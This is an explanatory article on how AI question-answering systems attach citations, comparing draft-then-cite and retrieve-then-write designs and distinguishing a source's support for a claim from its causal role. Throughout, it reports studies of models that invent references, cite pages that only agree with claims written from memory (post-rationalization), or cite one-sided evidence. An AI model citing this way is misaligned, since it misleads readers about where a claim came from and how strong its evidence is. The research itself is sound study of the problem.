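# Post hoc citation in AI answers and whether the cited sources support the claims

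## How AI answers come to have citations

Post hoc citation means writing a text first and attaching sources to it afterwards. People do it, and so do some AI systems. The systems that answer questions with links include ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and the "deep research" tools that produce long reports. Some systems of this kind add citations post hoc, while others fetch documents before they write and cite them as they go. Both processes produce similar-looking paragraphs with small links, and readers usually can't tell which one was used.

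### Memory, retrieval and markers

The text in all these systems comes from a large language model, a program that has learned to predict what comes next from a very large amount of writing. Training stores a good deal of information in the model's parameters, the numbers it computes with. Researchers call this information parametric memory. The model can use it to answer a question without consulting a document, such as what the capital of Germany is, but it generally can't say reliably where the information came from. It can write text that looks like a reference, but early results were poor. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which ChatGPT's answers were right or partly right about half the time, but only 14% of the references it suggested existed.

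The usual remedy is retrieval. The system turns the user's question into search queries, a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the system adds passages from those pages to the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, observed this step by sending 651 questions about US home internet service to a small ChatGPT model with web search, 13 times each. On average, the model split a question into about four queries, consulted 26 pages and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its list but only 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. All 22,315 addresses it cited came from its own searches. However, two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 2.7% of their queries and 15% of their cited pages.

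A model that retrieves pages can still draw on its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training. Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that wasn't in the question, the brand wasn't in any cited page either. Some of those names may have come from pages that the model read but did not cite. But at equal support from the cited pages, the odds of a brand appearing in an answer were 5.8 times as high if the model also recommended it with search off, which suggests that memory is at least part of the explanation.

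The link starts as a citation marker, a short code in the model's output that identifies a source. OpenAI's *Citation formatting*, a guide for developers, describes the process. The developer gives every document or passage an ID. The model writes the ID between special opening and closing characters, next to the text the source is meant to support, and ordinary software then turns the code into a link. In one of the guide's examples, the marker refers to lines 8 to 13 of the first file that the first search returned. The software can reject an ID that the model made up by checking it against the list of valid IDs, but this check can't detect a valid ID for the wrong document.

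Developers also choose how much source text one citation marker points to, which can be a whole document, a block of a few sentences, or a range of lines. Citing a whole document is easiest for the model but hardest for the reader, who may have to search forty pages for one sentence. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) reviewed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found that 43% cited at the document level, 40% at the paragraph level, and only 12% at the sentence level.

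### From an answer to its claims

Checking a cited answer starts with splitting it into claims. A claim is a single statement that a reader can check on its own. A source supports a claim if a reader would find the claim stated or clearly implied in it.

A short example shows how quickly this gets fiddly. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, discuss a system's reply to a question about how long a character called Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The reply was that in the novel *The Choice*, Gabby is in a coma for three months. The word "novel" carried markers for documents 0 and 4, and the title carried markers for documents 0, 3 and 4. Nothing followed "three months". Taken apart, the sentence leaves the reader with these jobs:

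- *The Choice* is a novel. The reader opens documents 0 and 4 and looks for a passage that describes the book that way.
- The story with Gabby in it is *The Choice*. The reader opens documents 0, 3 and 4 to see whether they concern this book, although the question had already supplied the title.
- Gabby is in a coma at some point in the story. No marker belongs to this claim in particular, so the reader has to guess that the documents above cover it.
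- The coma lasts three months. This is the thing the user asked, and it has no source. The reader can search all three documents for it or go and look elsewhere.

All five markers might be correct, and an evaluation that averaged over the markers present would then give this answer a perfect score. Wallat and colleagues warn that many low-value citations can distort the score in this way.

The words next to a marker are often too few to make a claim by themselves. In another of their examples, the system replies that the emperor penguin is the "tallest" or biggest penguin in the world, with a marker directly after "tallest". The reader has to reconstruct the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world before looking for it in the source. "Biggest" may then be a separate claim, since a page that lists only heights doesn't establish which species is heaviest.

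Some sentences need no source. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples common knowledge, such as the fact that humans can walk but cannot fly, and sentences that only announce what the answer will cover next. Counting these as missing citations makes a system look worse than it is, so anyone who measures citation quality has to decide early which sentences need citations.

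### When the sources arrive and when the markers do

People tend to describe the order of work as one choice, citing before or citing after. It is really two. A system can fetch its sources before or after it writes, and it can assign markers while it writes or in a later pass. The combinations in use look like this:

| Arrangement | When the system fetches sources | When it assigns markers | Label |
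|---|---|---|---|
| Write from memory, then search | After writing | After writing | Draft-then-cite |
| Retrieve, write, then match passages | Before writing | After writing | Partly draft-then-cite, partly retrieve-then-write |
| Retrieve and write with inline citations | Before writing | During writing | Retrieve-then-write |
| Choose the evidence, then write each sentence from it | Before writing | Before each sentence | Retrieve-then-write |

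In the simplest form of post hoc citation, the model answers from memory, and a separate step then looks for sources to cite. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) uses a version of the second step as a baseline. After a Gemma model has written the answer, software splits the answer and a set of documents into sentences and looks for the best matches between them. It uses BM25, a formula that scores shared words, and a small embedding model, which represents sentences as lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. Either method can find a sentence that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim.

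In the retrieve, write and match arrangement, the model has the sources as it writes, but the system adds the citations afterwards. Anthropic built its Research feature this way in 2025, using several agents (models that run in a loop with tools such as search). According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a lead agent plans the work, sub-agents search the web and report back, and the lead agent combines their findings. A CitationAgent then goes through the documents and the report to work out where citations belong. Wallat and colleagues describe a looser variant, in which the system finds its citations through a separate search from the one that informed the answer. The model that wrote the answer may never have received a page cited this way.

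In inline citation, the model adds citation markers as it writes the answer. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, a 2026 paper on why AI answers pass over some web pages, includes an example prompt that tells the model to use only the search results supplied and to follow every sentence immediately with a citation that supports all the information in it. The model produces the marker as it does any other text, by predicting what comes next. It usually writes a sentence before picking a source for it, so inline citation is closer to post hoc citation than the name suggests.

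Choosing the evidence first closes that gap as far as anyone has managed by changing the order of steps alone. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch et al., 2024), the model first copies out the relevant passages from the documents and groups them, with one group for each planned sentence. It then writes the sentences one at a time, each from its own group and the sentences already written. The group serves as the citation, so nobody has to find a source for the finished sentence.

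Researchers use inconsistent labels for these designs. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems by when the citation markers appear, and both of its categories include systems with retrieval. Schreieder and colleagues classify systems by when the search happens. Anthropic's design would therefore count as post hoc under one scheme and as "post-retrieval", which is nearly the opposite, under the other. Schreieder and colleagues also use "pre-hoc" for searching before writing, while Qian and colleagues use it for markers that the model writes as part of the text. *C²-Cite* (2026) applies "post-hoc" to methods that trace a finished answer back to its sources through the model's internal signals rather than by running a search. Readers therefore need to know which design was tested before they can interpret a finding that post hoc citation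 does better or worse.

Of the published approaches that draw on outside documents, Schreieder and colleagues classified 58% as searching before writing the answer and 18% as searching afterwards. In most of the rest, the user supplies the documents. These are shares of papers found in a February 2025 search, so they give little indication of how many deployed products work each way.

Current deep-research systems are harder to place in the table because several models handle the material in turn. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes with citations from the condensed material, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. The paper compares this to a game of telephone. The system as a whole retrieves before it writes, but the model that writes the final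 sentence may have seen only a summary of a summary, and a citation marker can be lost or attached to the wrong sentence at any hand-off. In MS-Agent, one of the systems studied, the orchestrator plans the report before any search takes place.

### Wrong references and wrong claims about sources

Human authors get citations wrong too, and researchers have been auditing them for about forty years. Auditors distinguish two kinds of fault. A bibliographic mistake is an error in the reference itself, such as a misspelt name or a wrong page number. A quotation error is a reference that does not support what the author says it does, even if the author doesn't quote any words from it. A reference with a wrong page number may still lead to a paper that fully supports the claim, and a reference with no bibliographic mistakes may lead to a paper that found the opposite. Auditors can detect bibliographic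 mistakes by comparing the reference with the paper's title page, but they have to read the paper to detect quotation errors.

The same division between bibliographic errors and lack of support applies to AI systems, with web addresses in place of page numbers. The most extreme bibliographic error is a fabricated reference, to a work or page that does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that existing tests of deep-research systems check whether a source backs the claim but do not verify that the cited address exists. Software can easily do much of the work of verifying addresses. Checking support takes more work, for both machines and people, and human authors cite sources that don't support their claims often enough that their record is a useful yardstick for AI.

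Even a citation free of both faults may not show where the answer came from. In another example from Wallat and colleagues, a system answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and has two documents available. Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, and document 2 states that Berlin has the best night-life. Citing document 2 is an error, because it matches the answer only on the word "Berlin". Citing document 1 is correct, but the model may have drawn the answer from that document, or it may have produced "Berlin" from parametric memory and then cited the document because it agreed. The printed answer is identical either way. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization, and they call a citation faithful only if its source both supports the claim and had a causal part in producing it.

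For any citation in an AI answer, we can ask whether the source supports the claim and whether it helped produce the claim. For a simple fact such as the capital of Germany, only the first question matters much. The second starts to matter when the source is a long contract or clinical guideline that the reader can't easily check, and the citation is meant to assure them that the answer came from that document. If the system wrote the answer before searching for sources, it couldn't have used the retrieved page while writing, though the same page may have been in the model's training data. If the system retrieved the source first, the source could have influenced the answer, but finding out whether it did takes an experiment.

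## What it means for a citation to be supported and to be faithful

### The "according to" test

Defining support by what a reader would find in the source doesn't specify who the reader is or how much they may fill in themselves. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a more precise standard called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A statement s is attributable to the passage or passages P that a system cites for it if a generic hearer would agree, at a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

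In one example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies that he was 25. The cited Wikipedia paragraph gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but the reply counts as supported because readers can work it out from the two dates.

To apply the standard, Rashkin and colleagues had five paid annotators judge each output. The annotators first decided whether they could understand the output with the source hidden, because people who can see the source tend to fill in the gaps in vague sentences without noticing. Then they saw the source and decided whether it supported all of the information. Under the instructions, an output failed if it had misleading wording, missing context, a slightly changed detail or even one unsupported phrase.

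Pairs of annotators agreed on support 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the task. Two of the researchers also judged small samples, and individual annotators matched their verdicts on 86% of summaries and 78% of conversational answers. The researchers tended to be harsher when the wording was vague. The generic hearer is therefore an idealization, and careful people will disagree about a fair number of borderline citations.

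### Hard cases

Some claims need several sources at once. Rashkin and colleagues discuss the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, with evidence that the three films run for 178, 179 and 201 minutes. If each film's running time comes from a different page, the pages support the total only together, and an evaluation that tests each citation separately would count all three as bad. *SPIRE* (2026), a paper on retrieving evidence, avoids this with instructions to consider what a set of passages shows "when read together".

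An evaluator can split a sentence that joins two facts, such as Harrison's birth in 1943 and his album's release in 1968, and check each half against its own source. Splitting doesn't help with the total running time. The reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and to assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions. It seems fair to allow arithmetic and common knowledge here, but not a missing step for which a reader would want a separate source.

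Some claims only make sense in context. An evaluator can't check "he was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is. Rashkin and colleagues have the evaluator judge what linguists call an explicature, a rewording that keeps the meaning and can stand alone. In this example, the explicature is "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released." Replacing "he" with the name wouldn't be enough, because Harrison was 25 for only a year.

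A cited passage can also be unclear when read on its own. In one example, an answer about an award to Ann Veneman cites a passage that refers only to "she" and "veneman", and three of the five annotators rejected it. The rest of the page might have shown who was meant, so the verdict can depend on how much of a page counts as the source.

Research findings have a context too, which is the people or conditions studied. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), which classifies errors in scientific citations, calls it over-generalization when a citation stretches a specific finding into a broader claim. For example, a trial in people over 65 doesn't support a claim about patients in general. But if the preceding text in the answer limits the discussion to people over 65, "patients" may be fine, and a checker who sees only the sentence containing that word will wrongly judge it unsupported.

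Support is harder to judge when a source hedges. *SemanticCite* (2025), which describes a tool for checking citations, gives the example of a source reporting that some studies suggest compounds in coffee may lower the risk of certain cancers, but that the evidence is inconclusive. A claim that coffee cures cancer misrepresents this source. A claim that coffee lowers the risk of certain cancers is closer, but it fails the strict AIS test because it states as fact what the source reports as uncertain. *SemanticCite* has a middle category, partial support, for claims whose main point is in the source but which omit its caveats. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of citation choice in AI search, addresses the reverse case, giving only partial credit when a claim contains an important qualification that the cited passages don't support.

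*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) uses a looser definition, in which sentences are supporting evidence for a claim if, were they true, they would give a reader more reason to believe it. The hedged passage about coffee meets this definition, though it fails the stricter one. The looser definition is a reasonable one for evidence, but the stricter one suits citations better, since a reader who sees a flat statement with a link will expect the source to say the same thing without hedging.

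### Support without truth

A citation can pass the AIS test even if its source is wrong. If a web page misprints the release year of *Wonderwall Music* as 1986 and an answer repeats the year with a link to the page, the citation passes because the page does give that year. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth and source quality out of the standard, for other measures to assess.

A claim can also be true when its citation doesn't fully support it. One human-written answer in their data states that the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The year is correct, but the cited passage, which is about Liverpool football club, names the musical without giving a year.

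A system could get a perfect support score while copying errors from bad pages. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) suggest scoring sources separately for usefulness, so that a fact-checker can rank trustworthy sources above questionable ones and a report writer can prefer primary sources.

### Faithful citations

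Support concerns only the claim and the source, so it would be the same if a different model had written the sentence. Faithfulness also depends on how the sentence came about. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their 2024 paper, list four things that good citations need. Correctness is their word for support. Appropriateness means that the citation is relevant and meaningful, and comprehensiveness means that the citations cover the key points of the answer. The reply about Gabby's coma, with five markers on the book and none on the three months, falls short on both. The remaining requirement is faithfulness, and a citation is faithful if it meets these conditions:

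- The source is one of the documents that the model retrieved as context.
- The source supports the claim.
- The source causally affected the claim.

Other researchers have started to use this definition. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), a paper on an agent for sustainable finance, uses the same conditions and calls them existence, support and causality.

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the definition with the question about the capital of Germany. The system answers "Berlin" with a citation in every case, and the cases differ in what it cites and where the answer came from:

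| What the cited passage contains | Where "Berlin" came from | Does the passage support the claim? | Is the citation faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital | The passage | Yes | Yes |
| Berlin is the capital | The model's memory | Yes | No, it is post-rationalized |
| Only related information, such as that Bonn is no longer the capital | Retrieved text, including this passage | No | No |
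| Bonn is the capital | The model's memory | No | No |

A reader can catch the two unsupported citations by opening the links. The faithful and post-rationalized citations look identical, so telling them apart requires changing the input and rerunning the system.

Suppose a researcher edits the passage so that it names Bonn. If the model now answers "Bonn", it can evidently take its answer from the passage. If it still answers "Berlin", the original answer may have come from memory, or the model may have used the passage the first time and fallen back on memory only when the edit made the passage absurd. Wallat and colleagues allow for this second possibility. Their test requires that altering the source change either the claim or the process that produced it. They leave the test to future work because current methods can't observe the process well enough.

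Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) use a simpler working definition in *Cited but Unused*. They count a claim as coming from memory if the model repeats it after they have edited the passages to give a different value. This is much easier to measure, but it counts the fallback case as memory.

Wallat and colleagues also argue that adding irrelevant documents shouldn't change the citations if the answer stays the same. They tested this by planting words from the model's answer in irrelevant documents, and the model cited up to 57% of those documents.

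Papers use these terms inconsistently. Many use "faithfulness" to mean support, so a high faithfulness score may give no indication of whether the model used the source. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* uses "claim-citation faithfulness" to measure whether a citation supports the claim it follows. Hirsch and colleagues describe a sentence in a final report as faithful to a researcher agent's note, even though the web source attached to the note never supported the note's figures. *ProvenAI* (2026) uses "citation fidelity" for a match between the cited titles and a list of expected ones, and separately measures whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations. Worledge and colleagues call support "corroborative" attribution and influence "contributive" attribution, but their contributive sources are training documents, whereas Wallat and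 colleagues consider documents retrieved for the question.

### The argument for causal faithfulness

Why should anyone care whether the source influenced the sentence, if it supports the sentence? The argument that Wallat and colleagues give comes to roughly this:

1. Readers take a citation to show where a claim came from.
2. In fields such as law and medicine, the documents are often too complex for readers to check the claim easily, so they judge it by how credible the source is.
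3. The credibility of a source carries over to a claim only if the claim came from that source.
4. Models sometimes write a claim from memory and cite a document that agrees with it, and the result looks like a faithful citation.
5. Some readers will therefore trust claims for a reason that doesn't apply.

The premise about what readers assume is plausible but not well tested. Wallat and colleagues cite a dictionary that defines "attribute" as explaining something by indicating a cause. But a footnote in a book often means only that the reader can check the statement in the source, and few people would feel cheated to learn that the author had known the fact for years. Wallat and colleagues also cite some evidence that misleading explanations can raise users' trust, but acknowledge that the effect of misleading citations still needs testing.

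There is better evidence that post-rationalization happens. Abbas and colleagues tested six fairly small models and attributed 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims to the models' memory. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters added citations to 89% to 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as to claims that came from the passages. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

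Most of the argument rests on the premise about credibility, which is true only while nobody has checked the source. If a clinical guideline gives a dose and a doctor has confirmed that the answer gives the same dose for the same patients, the answer has the guideline's authority whether or not the model read the guideline first. If nobody has checked, it matters a lot whether the model read it, because a dose copied from the guideline is more likely to match it than a dose written from memory with the guideline attached. Causal faithfulness is useful to this reader mainly as a substitute for checking support, and an imperfect one, because a model can read a guideline and still get it wrong.

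### What a reader needs

The main objection is that readers need good evidence for a claim and don't need to know how the sentence was produced. Worledge and colleagues make the underlying point that the same corroborating sources would still apply if another model produced the same output. Researchers have long separated how someone arrived at an idea from whether it is right. A theorem that was first guessed and then soundly proved is as good as one derived step by step from the start.

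The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* draws a related distinction between the good reasons a person merely has for a belief and the reasons for which the person holds it. Someone might have excellent evidence that a bridge is safe but believe it's safe only because of a horoscope. A post-rationalized citation is similar, because the source can support the claim even though the model didn't base the claim on it.

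The objection holds for a reader who opens the source and finds the claim there, because they can base their own belief on the source and the model's basis for writing the sentence no longer matters. But a reader who doesn't open the source is relying on the system, so the system's basis for the claim matters a good deal to them.

Abbas and colleagues would dispute even this, because they hold that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim that was not generated from it. Taken alone, that seems too strong. If a model recalls a date and an encyclopedia happens to give the same date, the agreement ought to raise our confidence, as it does when two witnesses who haven't spoken to each other agree. But the agreement is much weaker evidence if the system went through passages until it found one that agreed, because that search would have found agreement for many false claims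 too.

### Searching only for agreement

Selection is also the best reply to the objection, because it can mislead even readers who check every link. For example, a model might draft the sentence "trials have found that the drug reduces pain" when two trials found a benefit and eight found none. If the system then searches for the sentence and cites only results that support it, it will cite the two favorable trials. Both are real and support the sentence as written, but a reader who opens them will still come away with the wrong idea about the drug.

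Worledge and colleagues define a measure that would detect this, attribution recall, which is the share of all relevant sources that the system cites. They give drug efficacy as a case where a reader might need every relevant study. But their formal definition counts only sources that corroborate the claim, so the evaluator would also have to look for studies that contradict it.

People do the same thing without AI. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes a German newspaper's report of a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The report stated that 22% of respondents thought ARD's programs leaned left, but omitted the 19% who considered it conservative. *Red Flags and Cherry Picking* (2026) examines a wiki page called the Scientific Blackpill along with the studies it cites. The researchers coded 75 instances of cherry-picking and rated the content as accurate in 14, false or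 deceptive in 6, and partially true in the rest.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that a similarity search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" returns papers that mention X and Y, whether they show the effect, refute it or study something else. If a later step keeps only the supporting passages, readers don't see the conflict. They want evaluations to include "contradiction transparency", so that a report shows where its evidence conflicts.

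It is less clear how much one-sided searching distorts the conclusion. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had a small Llama model write a passage for, against or on both sides of each of 500 claims, and used the passages to search for evidence. The supporting and refuting searches returned quite different documents, with an overlap of only 0.42 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Yet the fact-checking system's final verdicts stayed fairly stable. However, its last step could still refute the claim, and a system that only finds a link for a finished sentence has no such step.

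How a system searches for sources matters separately from how it writes each sentence. A system can read its sources first, write every sentence from them, cite them faithfully, and still mislead because its search returned only one side. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added accurate but one-sided documents to a collection on controversial questions, and the answers of all four models they tested moved toward that side. They note that an answer can restate one-sided sources accurately and score well on standard measures of faithfulness. Wallat and colleagues' definition doesn't address this problem either, since it applies to one claim and one source at a time and doesn't cover sources the system left out. Conversely, a system that writes first but then searches for opposing evidence could give a fair picture.

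Whether support is enough depends on the reader and the claim. A reader who opens the source to check a date, a name or the wording of a law needs only support. To check a claim about what the research shows, they also need to know what the system searched for and what it left out. A lawyer who relies on a summary of a long contract without rereading it has reason to want causal faithfulness, though an independent check of support would serve at least as well. Developers need to know what influenced an answer even when its citations are supported. If a system gives a wrong dose, they have to find out whether it came from a bad page or from what the model learned in training, and Worledge and colleagues observe that corroborating sources do little to explain why a model produced its output. Anyone who wants to pay authors for their contribution to an answer also needs to know which works influenced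 it.

### Is citing after writing unfaithful by design?

Wallat and colleagues describe post hoc citations as "unfaithful to the model by design". They apply this to systems that answer from memory and then search, and to systems that retrieve documents, write an answer and then run a separate search for citations. The plain version of draft-then-cite is unfaithful by definition, because the system finds the source only after the model has written the claim. Worledge and colleagues would still count a cited page as contributive if the model saw it in training and training without it would have changed the answer. But the citation step has no information about this, so any such match is a coincidence.

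This conclusion doesn't apply to every system that adds citations after writing the answer. If a later step matches finished sentences to the documents the writing model was given, as Anthropic's CitationAgent can, a sentence may well have come from the document it cites. Readers can't be sure that it did, but inline citations leave the same uncertainty. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) found that one small model placed inline citations largely by matching names between the question and the document, which can create an "illusion of verifiability", according to the paper.

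For claims that do come from memory, Wallat and colleagues suggest that the system leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. Leaving it out seems unhelpful to a reader who could have used the link. The system could instead keep the link and disclose that it wrote the sentence from memory and found the source afterwards.

A citation found after drafting can be faithful if the search can change the draft. Suppose a draft dates *Wonderwall Music* to 1967 and the search finds a page that gives 1968. If the system corrects the year, citing the page is faithful because the page determined the year in the final answer, even though the first version of the sentence came from memory.

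If the draft already gave the year as 1968 and the page confirms it, the answer stays the same. The page didn't produce the claim, but the system would have changed the answer if the page had given 1969. The citation can therefore pass a test that alters the source to see whether the answer changes.

Asking whether a claim rests on its cited source is like asking whether a belief rests on a reason, and philosophers disagree about what that requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common analysis is that a belief rests on a reason if the reason causes it. Paul Moser's version, which *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* discusses, requires the reason to causally sustain the belief, which it can do without having started it. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend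 to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. By analogy, a system's claims rest on its sources if it deletes or rewrites any claim for which it finds no support, but not if it keeps the claim and searches until it finds a page that supports it.

"Unfaithful by design" therefore fits draft-then-cite systems in which the search can't change the text, but it is too broad for systems that revise the draft. Even so, revision works on claims that are already in the draft. If the model left out the eight trials that found no benefit when it drafted from memory, there may be no sentence about them to correct.

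## Writing first and finding sources afterwards

A draft-then-cite system starts with a finished text and looks for sources that fit it. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, described an early system of this kind, and later ones still borrow from it. RARR takes text from any language model, searches the web for evidence about it, and edits what the evidence contradicts. A full pipeline has these steps, though many systems skip one or two:

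1. Split the draft into claims.
2. Decide which claims need a source.
3. Write a search query for each of those claims.
4. Retrieve pages and cut them into short passages.
5. Score each passage against the claim.
6. Attach a citation, revise the claim, or abstain, which means leaving the claim without a citation.

### From the draft to a set of passages

A system that splits a draft into separate claims also has to make each claim understandable on its own. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer about Mount Rainier in which one sentence begins with "It" and describes one of the world's most dangerous volcanoes, owing to the large population nearby. That sentence alone doesn't identify the volcano for a search engine, so the paper's system, FIDES, first has a model add the name. FIDES then splits the sentence,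 because one page may describe the danger and another the population. Splitting can lose the connection between the two facts. Separate pages may support "Mount Rainier is dangerous" and "many people live near Mount Rainier" even if no page says that the mountain is dangerous because many people live nearby.

RARR has no step for deciding which claims need a source. Gao and colleagues found that it struggled with statements like "Video games require electricity", which are so obvious that the search tends to return pages about related topics instead. A system can also cite too much. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tested a post hoc pass on answers about videos. One sentence originally cited the moment at 3:45 when an oscilloscope shows a current of 2 amps. After the pass, it had four citations, including one to the frame at 0:10 for the words "the circuit".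 The paper calls this "Citation Salad". The pass helped on a different set of videos because it added sources for scene details that the first answer had left uncited.

The wording of the query affects what the system finds. RARR has a model write questions about the draft and searches for those, although searching for the draft's own sentences would be simpler. Gao and colleagues compared the two methods on a sentence stating that Georgia is called the Peach State but California produces the most peaches. Searching for the sentence returned an article that repeated the claim about California. Asking which state produces the most peaches revealed that sources disagree, because it returned a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

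Questions also worked better on chatbot replies, which often depend on earlier turns of the conversation. With questions as queries, RARR's edits raised an automatic support score for these replies from 18.8% to 29.4%, compared with 19.0% to 19.6% with sentences as queries. But the questions can be off topic. Yan and colleagues give the example of "How tall is Mount Rainier?", generated for an answer that wasn't about its height. FIDES searches with the small claims themselves, which covers the draft more fully but again risks finding only pages that agree with it.

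Both systems fetch five pages per query, move a four-sentence window down each page, and keep the highest-ranked passage. Keeping only one passage reduces computation, but neither system checks whether the second-best passage contradicts it.

### Similar passages and supporting passages

The cheapest way to score a passage is by its similarity to the claim, measured by shared words or by embeddings. If c and p are the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces for the claim and the passage, their cosine similarity is:

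cos(c, p) = (c · p) / (|c| |p|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and generally much lower if the texts are about different things.

The passage nearest to a claim by either measure may not support it. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, a guide to a service that checks text against supplied passages, gives the example of a claim that *Titanic* starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet and a passage that names the stars as Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio. Both describe the cast of the same film and name the same actress, so most similarity measures would rate them as close. A passage that contradicts a claim but shares its wording can easily score higher than one that supports the claim in different words.

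Entailment is a stricter test than similarity because the passage must imply the claim. Models trained for this task usually classify pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Unlike a similarity score, these labels distinguish a contradiction, which is a reason to revise the claim, from a neutral passage, which is a reason to keep searching.

Either kind of score needs a threshold. Google Cloud's service has a default of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raising it produces fewer but stronger citations. Qian and colleagues found that thresholds for word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE were hard to set, and that citation precision was much worse with BLEU than with ROUGE.

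Entailment checks also make mistakes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites AttributionBench, a 2024 test on which even specially trained judge models leveled off at an F1 score of about 80%. (F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.) Most checkers also compare a claim with one passage at a time, so they miss support that is spread across several passages. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) suggests this is one reason Gemini and a pairing of GPT-4 with Google's Vertex platform left so many sentences uncited. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since ten passages can be combined in 1,023 ways.

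### A draft with 100 claims

Suppose a draft has 100 claims, 80 of them true, and assume for now that the checker makes no mistakes. The search finds support for 72 of the true claims. It also finds support for 5 of the false ones, on pages that repeat the error. That leaves 23 claims without support, of which 8 are true and 15 are false.

A system that always cites will attach the nearest page to each of the 23 unsupported claims, so 77% of its citations support their claims. Leaving those 23 uncited raises support to 100% but lowers coverage, the share of claims with any citation, from 100% to 77%. The text is unchanged and contains the same 20 false claims, 5 of which still have a citation that supports them.

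Abstaining still helps an attentive reader. About 94% of the cited claims are true (72 of 77), compared with 35% of the uncited ones (8 of 23), so a missing citation is a useful warning, which readers lose if every claim gets a citation.

To make the text itself more accurate, the system has to change it. It could delete the 23 claims. Or it could search for evidence against them and correct what it can, say 10 of the 15 false ones:

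| What happens to the 23 claims without support | Claims in the text | Citations | Citations that support the claim | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite the nearest page anyway | 100 | 100 | 77 | 80 | 20 |
| Leave them uncited | 100 | 77 | 77 | 80 | 20 |
| Delete them | 77 | 77 | 77 | 72 | 5 |
| Correct 10 false ones, leave the rest uncited | 100 | 87 | 87 | 90 | 10 |

The last three systems all score 100% for support, although the number of false claims ranges from 5 to 20. Attaching citations can't reduce the number of false claims, so revision matters more than attachment. Deletion removes the most errors but also loses 8 true claims. The 5 false claims with a supporting page remain in every row, and a stricter threshold won't remove them if the pages state the error plainly. The system would have to find a better source that contradicts them.

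Real checkers also involve a trade-off between coverage and support. If the checker wrongly rejects 8 of the 77 good citations and wrongly accepts 2 of the 23 bad ones, the abstaining system keeps 71 citations, of which 69 (97%) support their claims. Loosening the threshold would recover some of the 8 but also accept more of the bad ones.

### Systems that revise the text

RARR has a model compare the draft with each piece of evidence and decide whether they imply the same answer to the question used for the search. If they don't, the model makes a small edit to the draft. RARR rejects very large edits. Finally, it selects up to five passages as an "attribution report" for the whole text.

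An edit can look correct without being fully supported by the evidence. In one of the demonstrations that Gao and colleagues wrote for the model, the draft states that a sleeping person's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The edit changes this to two hours because the evidence gives an average of about two hours. But the evidence doesn't mention sleep, so strictly speaking it doesn't support the new sentence.

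Human judges assessed what share of the sentences had full support before and after RARR's edits, and how often the revision completely kept the original intent:

| Drafts | Support before | Support after | Intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning on yes-or-no questions | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Chatbot replies | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% |

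More than half of the sentences still lacked full support. An older editor, EFEC, raised support to between 48% and 52%, but it kept the original intent in only 6% to 40% of cases, often because it condensed a whole passage into one sentence. Gao and colleagues point out that a system could score perfectly on support by replacing the draft with a copy of any web page. Support scores for systems that revise drafts therefore mean little without a measure of how much of the draft was kept.

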